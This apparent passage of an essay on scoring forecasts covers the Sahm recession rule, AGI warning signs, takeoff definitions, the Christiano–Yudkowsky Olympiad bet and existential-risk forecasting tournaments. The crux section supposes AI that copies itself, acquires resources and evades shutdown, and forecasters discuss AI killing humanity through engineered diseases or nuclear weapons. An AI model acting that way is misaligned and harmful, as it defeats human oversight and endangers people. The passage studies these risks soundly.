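| Lowest three-month average | 3.60 | 3.57 |
| May, June, July 2024 | 4.0, 4.1, 4.3 | 3.9, 4.1, 4.2 |
| Latest three-month average | 4.13 | 4.07 |
| **Reading for July 2024** | **0.53** | **0.50** |

On the revised figures, the July reading is exactly at the threshold. If the Bureau cut any of the three 2024 rates by another tenth of a point, the July signal would disappear. It has already disappeared if the threshold is "more than 0.5", as EconoTimes states it. Using unrounded unemployment rates also puts July below the threshold. Michaillat and Saez (2024), in *Has the Recession Started?*, did this and got 0.49 for July and 0.54 for August. The August reading is still 0.57 in the April 2026 vintage, so the 2024 signal remains even without July.

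Revisions can also change an indicator's long-run record. One rival rule uses the same calculation with a threshold of 0.3 points, and a chart seemed to support it by showing that it missed no recessions. Econbrowser pointed out that the chart had apparently used revised data, and that the rule had given three false alarms on the figures available at the time. Michaillat and Saez found no false alarm by the Sahm rule between 1960 and 2022, while the Congressional Research Service listed one in 1976, probably because Michaillat and Saez used later, unrounded figures.

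A fair score for a warning uses the real-time series, because people can act only on the figures they have at the time. If Congress had adopted Sahm's plan, the July 2024 reading would have triggered payments worth 0.7% of GDP, or about $200 billion, to households in a growing economy. A revision in 2025 could not have reversed those payments. Sahm foresaw some of this risk and suggested a version in which Congress would vote after the trigger.

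By contrast, whoever decides whether a recession happened should use the best later data, as long as the resolution criterion specifies the data vintage in advance. Forecasts about AI need the same two rules, since researchers also revise their measurements of AI systems.

### A resolver that never announces a "no"

A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private organisation of economists, decides when the US has been in recession. It defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. According to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, the committee looks at six main monthly measures, including income, employment and industrial production, but has no fixed rule for weighing them.

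Judgement has some advantages. The 2020 recession lasted only two months, and the committee counted it because the fall in activity was so deep and widespread. The popular rule that a recession is two consecutive quarters of falling GDP would have missed the 2001 recession. Since its creation in 1978, the committee has also never changed a date it announced, so forecasters can rely on its decisions.

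The committee has taken between 4 and 12 months to announce that the economy had passed its peak, the point after which a recession begins. In 1991 and 2020, the recession was already over when the committee announced that it had begun. This delay makes a fast indicator like the Sahm rule useful, but it also means that nobody could officially score the 2024 signal for many months.

The committee also never announces that a recession did *not* happen. As of August 2026, the latest recession on the NBER's list was the one in 2020, but the committee could in principle still add one for 2024, so a forecaster has to set a deadline. For example, the July 2024 signal might count as a hit if the committee announced by the end of 2025 that a peak had occurred between January and October 2024, and as a false alarm otherwise. That deadline would allow more time than the committee has ever taken to announce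 a peak, and the signal would have become a false alarm on 1 January 2026.

### Why the earlier record looked better than it was

The 0.50 threshold comes from historical data rather than economic theory. Krugman wrote that it seems to work best on that data, and Michaillat and Saez describe it as the lowest threshold that gives no false alarms between 1960 and 2022. If someone picks a threshold because it gives no false alarms in a period, its clean record in that period is not evidence that it will give none later. This is overfitting, in which a rule matches accidents of past data along with any lasting pattern.

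Nine recessions are also too few to establish that a rule is reliable. A rule that catches 72% of recessions in the long run would still catch nine out of nine about 5% of the time. If economists tried twenty such rules and the rules' successes were independent, the chance that at least one had a perfect record would be about two in three, and they would publish that one. Variants of one rule are not independent, so the real chance would be lower, but there are many variants to choose from. Three averaging lengths, three look-back periods and ten thresholds make 90 rules.

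A rule is better tested on data that its author did not use to choose it. Since Sahm proposed her rule, it has correctly signalled one recession and given one false alarm. The recession was in 2020, when unemployment jumped to 14.8% and almost any rule based on unemployment would have triggered. According to Michaillat and Saez, the rule breaks down in US data from before 1960. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) reports that it identifies only 4 of 11 recessions in Japan. The Japanese result is weaker evidence against the rule, because Sahm designed it for the American labour market.

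### Count it, explain it away or change the rule

The simplest response to the 2024 false alarm is to add it to the rule's record. According to the Congressional Research Service, nine of the ten signals before 2024 were right, or nine of twelve if the early signals of 1959 and 1969 count as false alarms. Adding 2024 lowers the share from 90% to 82%, or from 75% to 69%. The rule is still informative, since the United States was in recession for only about 14% of the time between 1945 and 2020, but its record no longer supports treating a signal as proof that a recession has begun.

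Another response is to attribute the false alarm to labour force growth, as Sahm did. Her explanation deserves more credit than most because she had warned nine months earlier that the rule might fail, and it may be the right explanation for the rise in unemployment. But the rule made no exception for labour force growth, so the 2024 signal still belongs in its record. Anyone who wants to add an exception now would also have to apply it to earlier signals and discard any hits that came when the labour force was growing as quickly, so that the exception doesn't remove only failures.

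The author can also change the rule. Raising the threshold to 0.60 would remove the 2024 signal, and someone could then claim that the new rule avoided that false alarm. That claim would be illegitimate, because the false alarm was the reason for choosing 0.60. A change is legitimate if the author announces and dates it, applies it only to later signals, and leaves the old rule's record in place. The new rule must then be scored on new data, as the earthquake models were once their code was frozen. Before the July figures came out, Sahm suggested that the threshold might need to be higher in current conditions, but she gave no number or end date, so the suggestion could be used to excuse almost any later false alarm.

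Michaillat and Saez did better in September 2024, when they published a new rule that requires unemployment to rise and job vacancies to fall, with an exact formula and a threshold of 0.3 points. They chose the threshold using data from 1960 to 2022, then tested the rule retrospectively on data from 1929 to 1959, where it identified every recession.

They also gave a probability, which Sahm's rule lacks. They assumed that the chance of a recession rises in a straight line from zero at a reading of 0.3 to 100% at 0.8. The August 2024 reading was 0.54, so they put the chance that the economy was in recession at 48%. With no recession, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.23, compared with 0.02 for a reference forecast of 14%. One outcome can't settle whether their rule is better than Sahm's, but past recessions give little support for the straight line. The reading eventually reached at least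 0.8 in all nine recessions and never rose above 0.3 in quiet periods, so the new rule's perfect record gave them no way to estimate the chance of a recession from a reading of 0.54.

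## Definitions and bets about sudden AI progress

Sahm designed her rule to signal when to act, so that Congress would not have to argue about it. In October 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that there would never be such a signal for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Other researchers have since tried to identify early signs of AGI, define what would make its arrival sudden, and bet on whether it will be sudden.

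### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out questionnaires. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argues that nobody wants to look panicky, so people hide their worry and mistake each other's calm for safety. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

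Yudkowsky predicted that no event short of a working AGI would do the same for AI. Researchers can dismiss any milestone by saying that the task was easier than it had looked, as they did with chess after a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Even insiders misjudge how close they are. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. The *October 2017 newsletter* (2017) of MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, quoted his conclusion that those who wait will not act "until it's too late to help much, in the best case".

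The prediction would fail only if a sign appeared that everyone accepted. Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, replied that even fire alarms don't meet this standard. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by actors stayed in the room while a real alarm rang. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then readily followed someone in a vest. Grace thinks alarms work mostly by waking people up, or because an authority has already decided that everyone must leave when one rings.

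Grace also doubts that people need a single decisive event. Concern about the ozone layer and about early genetic engineering began with a few scientists who risked embarrassment, looked for evidence and made it easier for others to speak. In both cases concern grew without an alarm, but it took years. She concedes that this process doesn't look obviously up to the challenge of AI, and it would be far too slow for a transition that took weeks.

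Her most useful point for anyone designing a warning indicator is that people build fire alarms. Someone chooses how much smoke will set off the alarm, and everyone learns beforehand what the alarm means. They set this rule before there is any emergency, when caution doesn't look like fear. Yudkowsky may be right that no AI milestone will alarm everyone by itself, but an institution could still announce in advance which milestone it will treat as an alarm.

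### Choosing the milestones

Cremer and Whittlestone's method for finding "canaries", the milestones that give early warning of a larger change, has three steps:

1. **Collect milestones.** Organisers ask experts only about what they know at first hand. A machine-learning researcher describes the limits of today's methods, and a psychologist describes human abilities that machines lack. Overcoming each limitation becomes a milestone, and a wider survey can check which ones matter.
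2. **Draw the map.** The experts draw arrows from each milestone to those it helps make possible. They can draw separate maps and merge them in a moderated discussion, or draw one together and vote where they disagree.
3. **Read off the canaries.** These are either hubs, which have many outgoing arrows, or bottlenecks, which block the only route to something important.

To illustrate the method, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts about what kept machine learning from human-level performance. They drew the arrows in the causal graph themselves and found three candidate warning signs.

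| Candidate canary | What an AI system would be able to do | What it might make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Variable binding | Represent the parts of an input as separate, abstract items | Grammar, mathematical reasoning, forming concepts, flexible memory |
| Flexible memory | Store, recognise and reuse knowledge | Learning continually, revising old interpretations |
| Positing unobservables | Use ideas that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention | Reasoning about causes |

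AI systems have since become very good at mathematics. If the map was right, variable binding should have improved first. But Cremer and Whittlestone named no test for this canary, so nobody can tell whether variable binding did improve first or whether AI became good at mathematics by a route missing from the map.

Cremer and Whittlestone expect such maps to need frequent revision, since one newly discovered arrow can turn an ordinary milestone into a hub. They suggest a low threshold for calling something a canary because they think monitoring some false ones is better than missing a large change. A good map could also help researchers reach dangerous capabilities sooner. Because the arrows show order but not time, a canary might appear years before the event or only days before it.

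### Two measures of suddenness

Researchers call AI's shift from minor to overwhelming influence its "takeoff". In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to tell a slow takeoff from a fast one. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) quotes his definition, under which a takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the recent rate. The table shows two invented paths, both starting from an output of 100.

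| Year | Slow path: growth | Output | Fast path: growth | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 110 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 15% | 127 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 20% | 152 | 4% | 110 |
| 4 | 30% | 197 | 6% | 117 |
| 5 | 50% | 296 | 9% | 127 |
| 6 | 100% | 592 | 100% | 255 |

On the slow path, output rises from 110 at the end of year 1 to 296 at the end of year 5, so it completes a four-year doubling before the one-year doubling in year 6. On the fast path, output grows by only 24% over the same four years, then doubles in one year.

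A takeoff can meet the definition of "slow" and still seem fast to most people living through it. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* models an economy in which AI output triples every year and adds to human output. If human output stays constant, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output. Four years earlier, AI output was only about 1% of human output. The whole economy grows by 98% over those four years, just short of the doubling needed to count as slow. If AI output grew 2.5-fold a year instead, the takeoff would count as slow.

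A fast takeoff would also be very unusual by historical standards. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years before it had ever doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one in the preceding six thousand years, when farming began. Estimates of output that far back are rough.

The other measure applies to any technology with a record of past performance. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines the size of a discontinuity as how many years early the progress arrived. In its worked example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but it took only five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to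 100 years moderate and one of more than 100 years large. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out.

Whether a result counts as a discontinuity depends heavily on how the analyst draws the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a steady trend in warship sizes. But warship growth had been accelerating, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of a curve that reflects this. Anyone who plans to announce a discontinuity in AI should therefore publish the trend line before the new result comes in.

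AI Impacts studied 38 trends it suspected of containing jumps and found large, robust jumps in 12. The first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight. The ratings of the best chess programs showed no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the boom in deep learning, showed no such jump either, but AI Impacts had only two earlier years of data to compare it with.

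Some of the jumps were foreseeable. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for years before 1919, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). When their range reached about 1,600 miles, the speed record for the crossing suddenly rose about fourfold. Anyone tracking their range could have predicted this jump. Likewise, AI agents might become steadily more reliable for years with little effect on the economy, until they are reliable enough to work alone. An indicator of their reliability would then give earlier warning than one of economic output.

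Christiano's measure can be applied only after the economy has changed, whereas a discontinuity can be calculated as soon as someone tests the new system, which may be before it does any harm. Physicists could have measured the jump in explosive power at the first nuclear test, three weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima, although the public didn't know about the test. Christiano's measure could confirm a slow takeoff early enough to be useful, because a four-year doubling of output might be complete years before the most dangerous period. But it can confirm a fast takeoff only after output has doubled within a year, when the danger may have passed or the damage may already be done. If AI killed everyone before it had much effect on output, as Yudkowsky expects, nobody could apply the test, just as nobody could score a correct forecast of extinction.

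### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a bet that would test their disagreement about takeoff. Christiano's 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* describes the one they chose. In the comments, Yudkowsky named outcomes he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a four-year doubling of the world economy before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on growth but found it unsatisfying that Yudkowsky could win only shortly before the world ended. He suggested paying out early, for example if the economy grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. On the fast path in the table, Yudkowsky would have collected about six months before the doubling finished.

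They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students with six problems. The terms were:

- **Event:** an AI built before the contest performs well enough for a gold medal, under the contest's time limits
- **Window:** the contests of 2022 to 2025
- **Probabilities:** 8% from Christiano and 16% from Yudkowsky
- **Stake:** reputation, measured in bits

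A forecaster gains one bit for giving the actual outcome twice the probability that the other gave it. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit, because his 16% is twice Christiano's 8%. If none did, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% is only about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", and Christiano asked him to name a higher figure if he had one, so that Yudkowsky would lose more if no AI won gold. Yudkowsky didn't name one, so Christiano treated his forecast as exactly 16%.

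An existing prize challenge for Olympiad gold also required the developer to make the AI's code public before the contest. Yudkowsky left this condition out because it could make the forecast fail even if an AI was able to win gold. For the last contest, Christiano wrote on the Manifold betting page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he would decide the bet by whether there was a credible public announcement about an AI built before 15 July 2025.

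OpenAI and Google both announced gold-level results that month. Manifold resolved its market to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the outcome. Yudkowsky won with a Brier score of 0.71 to Christiano's 0.85 (lower is better), but he did much worse than a forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25. Soon after the market opened, a trader pushed its price down from 58% to 40%, but even a 40% forecast would have scored 0.36, better than either of them.

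Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests. His rule normally counted problem 6 as the hardest, but sometimes problem 3, depending on their subjects. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system solved problem 6, which only five contestants had managed. But problem 6 was algebra that year and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest under the rule, and the system failed to solve it. In 2025 the OpenAI and Google systems solved every problem except the sixth.

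Christiano wrote down in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff, meaning a fast one, from 30% to perhaps 50%. By Bayes's rule, this implies that he thought a gold medal was about 2.3 times as likely if AI was heading for a hard takeoff (roughly 13%) as if it was not (roughly 6%). Without a gold medal, his probability of a hard takeoff should have fallen only to about 28%.

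Even the larger change is generous, given the limits Christiano listed. He had never worked on automated theorem proving, and his forecast was mostly intuition. There was almost no trend to extrapolate. Investment in the field had been low, so rapid gains would be weak evidence about whether progress can jump in crowded fields. AI had also reached silver level a year before the medal, so although the medal surprised Christiano, it was not an obvious break in the trend. Researchers have since looked for short-term questions on which the two camps' predictions differ more clearly.

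### Tightening Anthropic's forecast

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. In late 2025, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, restated this prediction in a form that could be proven wrong.

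| Anthropic's wording | Redwood's version |
|---|---|
| "Powerful AI" | AI that can fully or almost fully automate AI research, remote scientific research at most organisations in most relevant fields, and the vast majority of remote office jobs |
| "Early 2027" | The first third of 2027, or at most the first half |
| "We expect" | A probability of about 50% |
| No condition for failure | The forecast has failed if AI obviously can't do any of these things by the start of July 2027 |

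Redwood had to guess what probability Anthropic assigned because the company's statements varied. Anthropic used "we expect" in a blog post, but wrote in its formal submission to the government that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Redwood's author put the chance of powerful AI arriving in time at about 6%. Anthropic's Brier score will be 0.25 either way. Redwood's will be about 0.004 if powerful AI doesn't arrive in time and 0.88 if it does.

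A failure would be only 1.9 times as likely with a 6% chance of success as with a 50% chance, so it would be modest evidence against Anthropic's view. If Anthropic had meant 25%, the ratio would be 1.25 and the failure would be very weak evidence. Anthropic could easily claim after the deadline that it had meant 25%, because it never stated a number.

Redwood's version still has gaps. If AI can automate AI research but not most office jobs in July 2027, the forecast will not have failed under the rule in the table, but it will not clearly have come true either. Redwood expects the first criterion to be the easiest to judge, at least for employees of AI companies, but those employees have a stake in the answer. A company might also keep its best system secret, which would delay a public verdict.

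Because July 2027 is a long time to wait, Redwood also worked out what should happen earlier if powerful AI arrived in March 2027. It took the order of events from the AI 2027 scenario and shortened the timetable. AI would make research engineers at AI companies 1.8 times as productive by March 2026 and five times as productive by September. In December it would automate their engineering work almost completely. Redwood itself expected December 2026 to look roughly like March 2026 in this timetable. The two forecasts differ enough to be told apart before the deadline, but only the companies can measure their engineers' productivity well.

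An indicator that is easier to measure can be a worse measure of AI progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood judged that this had not come true and that the share of code written by AI was a poor measure of progress. Anthropic employees reported that AI sped up their work by only 20% to 40%, although it was probably already writing most of their code.

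### The Metaculus question on weak AGI

Forecasting sites face the same problem when they ask about AGI. Metaculus has a long-running question on when the first "weakly general" AI system will be publicly announced. To qualify, a single system must pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human), work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT exam, and learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Metaculus requires the system to be "unified", so that four separate programs joined together don't count. A unified system can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress in the game.

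These criteria don't always match what people mean by AGI. A developer could train one neural network on exactly these four tasks, and it might meet the criteria while being poor at most others. A far more general system might not count because nobody had tested it on an old video game. The question was still open in late 2025. By then AI had reached Olympiad gold, which is much harder than the SAT, but no developer had shown one system passing all four tests. People quote the forecast date as the arrival of AGI, but it partly reflects guesses about when someone will run the tests.

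Critics of the question have suggested asking directly whether AI can do AI research as well as the best staff at AI companies. That is closer to what worries people, but some fear a yes would come too late to act on. Metaculus has also tried an earlier sign, asking when AI could build a programming system that writes speech-recognition software "from scratch". Some forecasters argued that coding models could already do this by combining standard programs with public data, but the question's background section was about AI that designs better versions of itself. A stricter version could require a new design that beats the best existing one on a named test.

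## Forecasting tournaments on existential risk

Nobody would be left to resolve a question about human extinction as "yes", whereas Metaculus can resolve its question about weakly general AI once a developer runs the four tests. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, still held a large tournament on such extinction questions in 2022. The Institute could not wait for the outcomes, so it rewarded people for predicting each other's forecasts. In a follow-up project, it looked for short-term questions whose answers would change people's long-term forecasts. By late 2026, enough of the short-term AI questions had resolved to show who had predicted AI progress best.

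### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. About half were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions a year or two ahead. The others were experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Hadshar's summary of the AI results, written with the Institute, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but these figures are probably reversed, because 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.

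The tournament had four stages. Forecasters first worked alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams. In the last stage, each mixed team read another team's reasoning. The Institute gave prizes for accuracy and for written explanations that helped other people forecast better.

The table shows the median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

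| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' probability of a catastrophe was 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but less than six times theirs for 2100. Only about 30 AI experts answered, so their medians are less certain.

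Forecasters who gave low probabilities argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, that millions of people live in remote places, and that humanity would defend itself. Those who gave high probabilities answered that AI could use many means, including engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, and might need to succeed only once. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as one caused by AI. Yet when the Institute asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the dangers, AI got the largest share.

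Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side in the persuasion tournament materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

### Forecasts that resolve too late

Nobody could collect a prize after an extinction, so a forecaster who cares only about the prize can say zero.

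If a catastrophe is survivable, someone will be able to score a forecast of it for 2100, but many of the forecasters will be dead by then. At 5% interest, a $1,000 prize payable in 2100 was worth about $22 in 2022, which is little reward for weeks of research. Forecasters also can't learn from mistakes they won't discover for 78 years. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, identify slow feedback as a basic obstacle to using tournaments for existential risk, along with the difficulty of finding short-term proxies for long-run outcomes.

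### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a reward that organisers can pay immediately. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two independent teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. A smaller squared distance between the prediction and that median earns a larger prize.

Suppose the five members of one team put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%, for a median of 2%. On the other team, Dana predicts that this median will be 3% and Eli predicts 12%. Dana is off by one percentage point and Eli by ten, so their squared errors are 1 and 100. Dana gets the larger prize as soon as the forecasts are in, whatever happens by 2100.

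The method depends on what Dana believes about the other team. If she thinks its members are studying the same evidence carefully, her best guess at their median is also her best guess at the truth. But if she expects them to give a lazy answer, she should predict that answer even if she believes it is wrong.

Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick internet search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody can gain by changing their answer alone, so the prize by itself does not favour the serious estimate. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they must do it too if they want to match her number.

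This solution assumes that forecasters who work hard will reach the same answer. In the tournament, superforecasters and experts studied the same questions for months and still disagreed by a factor of five or more. A forecaster trying to predict the other group's median therefore had to estimate that group's biases as well as the risk.

### Does it reward truth or agreement?

The best evidence for reciprocal scoring is an experiment in which Karger and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to three groups. One group predicted other people's forecasts, another predicted real outcomes under a proper scoring rule, and a control group had no reward for accuracy. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the control group. Karger and colleagues also had superforecasters use the method to rank 13 US government policies by their effect on COVID-19 deaths, and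 they report that the ranking holds up in hindsight. This is weaker evidence, because nobody can observe how many people would have died under a different policy.

The experiment suggests that reciprocal scoring can motivate people about as well as ordinary scoring does. But the experimenters could check the answers to its questions, and forecasters on such questions usually have data and past cases that lead them towards the truth. There are no past cases of AI extinction, so two teams could agree because they share a mistake.

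Suppose Eli is right that the risk is 12%, and he knows that the other team will say 2%. Under reciprocal scoring, he would earn the best score by saying 2%, even though saying 12% would give him the best expected Brier score. Reciprocal scoring therefore pushes forecasters towards the consensus, as clients do when they judge forecasters by their reputation.

Karger and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, in which one forecaster finds an important article that the other team might miss. They recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). If each has a 1% chance, it rises to about 61%. Large teams therefore help more with facts that many people could find than with an argument about AI that few people would think of or accept.

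The 2022 tournament reduced the pressure to conform by asking forecasters for both their own probability and a prediction of what the superforecasters and experts would say. Eli could have written 12% for himself and still won a prize for predicting 2%. But the prize would have rewarded only his knowledge of other people's views, and the care he took over his own figure would not have affected his score. Predictions of other people's views are also easy to misreport. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute revised its report on a later survey because of an error over a question framed as such a prediction.

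In the tournament, the forecasters who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower risk estimates. The table compares the top fifth of each group with the whole group.

| Forecasters | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Top fifth of superforecasters | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Top fifth of AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

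If skill at predicting other people's forecasts correlates with skill at predicting the distant future, the lower figures deserve more weight. Hadshar casts doubt on this by noting that the superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts. The top fifth of the AI experts also contained only five people.

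### Twenty-two people look for a question

In April and May 2023, the Institute tried to find out why the two sides disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents worked together to find evidence that would change their minds. The Institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, whom it found mainly through staff at Open Philanthropy (the project's funder) and the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Pairs from opposite sides held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view.

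The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Nobody will be able to confirm either outcome on time, because extinction would leave no one to do it and a collapse would take a million years to qualify.

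The median sceptic started at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%, while the median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%. Even this small convergence was partly due to outside events. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited the growing response from governments and the public. Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason for the gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

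The participants and organisers collected about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's forecasts for 2100. They turned the best ideas into forecasting questions, and each participant estimated the chance of a "yes" and gave a new forecast for 2100 in that case. The organisers calculated the forecast for a "no" from those figures.

### How to calculate an expected shift

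A good crux must have a reasonable chance of going either way, and the answer must matter. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her forecast to 28%. Her forecast for a "no" then has to be 15.7%, because the two must average out to her present forecast:

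0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%

The expected shift is the size of each change multiplied by its probability:

0.35 × (28 − 20) + 0.65 × (20 − 15.7) ≈ 2.8 + 2.8 = 5.6 percentage points

The upward and downward parts are always equal, because if Alice expected her forecast to rise on average, she should raise it today. Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic version of this calculation, which gives more weight to changes in very small probabilities. By their measure, Alice would learn about 2% as much from this question as from an oracle who told her whether the catastrophe would happen.

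The same rule limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. Someone at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1%, because that possibility alone would put the present forecast above 0.1%. An event that would sharply raise a sceptic's forecast may therefore add very little to the expected shift, because the sceptic thinks it unlikely. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, but put the chance of that at only 0.25%.

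### The best questions

The table lists some of the most informative questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row do not always average out as Alice's do.

| Answer by 2030 is "yes" if... | Concerned: chance of yes | Their risk forecast if yes / no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Their risk forecast if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
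| At least three of five named AI safety researchers have halved their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers have declared war on each other for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Superforecasters think a technology able to cause extinction is over 90% likely by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |

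For each group, the most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds. That result is reasonable if those people would respond to new evidence, but the question is a poor warning indicator because it doesn't specify what that evidence would be.

Six questions, including some popular indicators, had no value for the median person in either group. Among them were whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year and whether the government would require testing of AI systems before release. Many participants saw little connection between growth and AI risk, and many thought 4% growth would not be very surprising.

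The question about evaluators was the best at bringing the two sides together, ranking first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, counting two slightly different wordings. Rosenberg and colleagues work through it for a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk forecast now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
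| Chance of "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk forecast if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk forecast if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two chances of a "yes" by averaging the odds geometrically, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap after the answer is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. One of the best questions that 22 people could find in eight weeks would be expected to close the gap by about one point out of 22.7. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%. They apparently took the percentage from their logarithmic measure and applied it to the gap in points.)

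Even that figure depends on whose probabilities one uses. Using only Yael's 31.5% probability of a "yes", the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. The expected gap narrows only when Blake's lower probability of a "yes" is included, which gives more weight to a "no" that would reassure Yael. A "yes" would widen the gap in percentage points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all.

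The wording adds some doubt. A sceptic called James pointed out that the answer could be "Yes, but only barely" if an AI had the three abilities in a very weak form. A concerned participant might imagine a much more alarming "yes" when giving a new forecast. Some concerned participants thought a "yes" would be good news, because it would mean evaluators had caught the problem in time.

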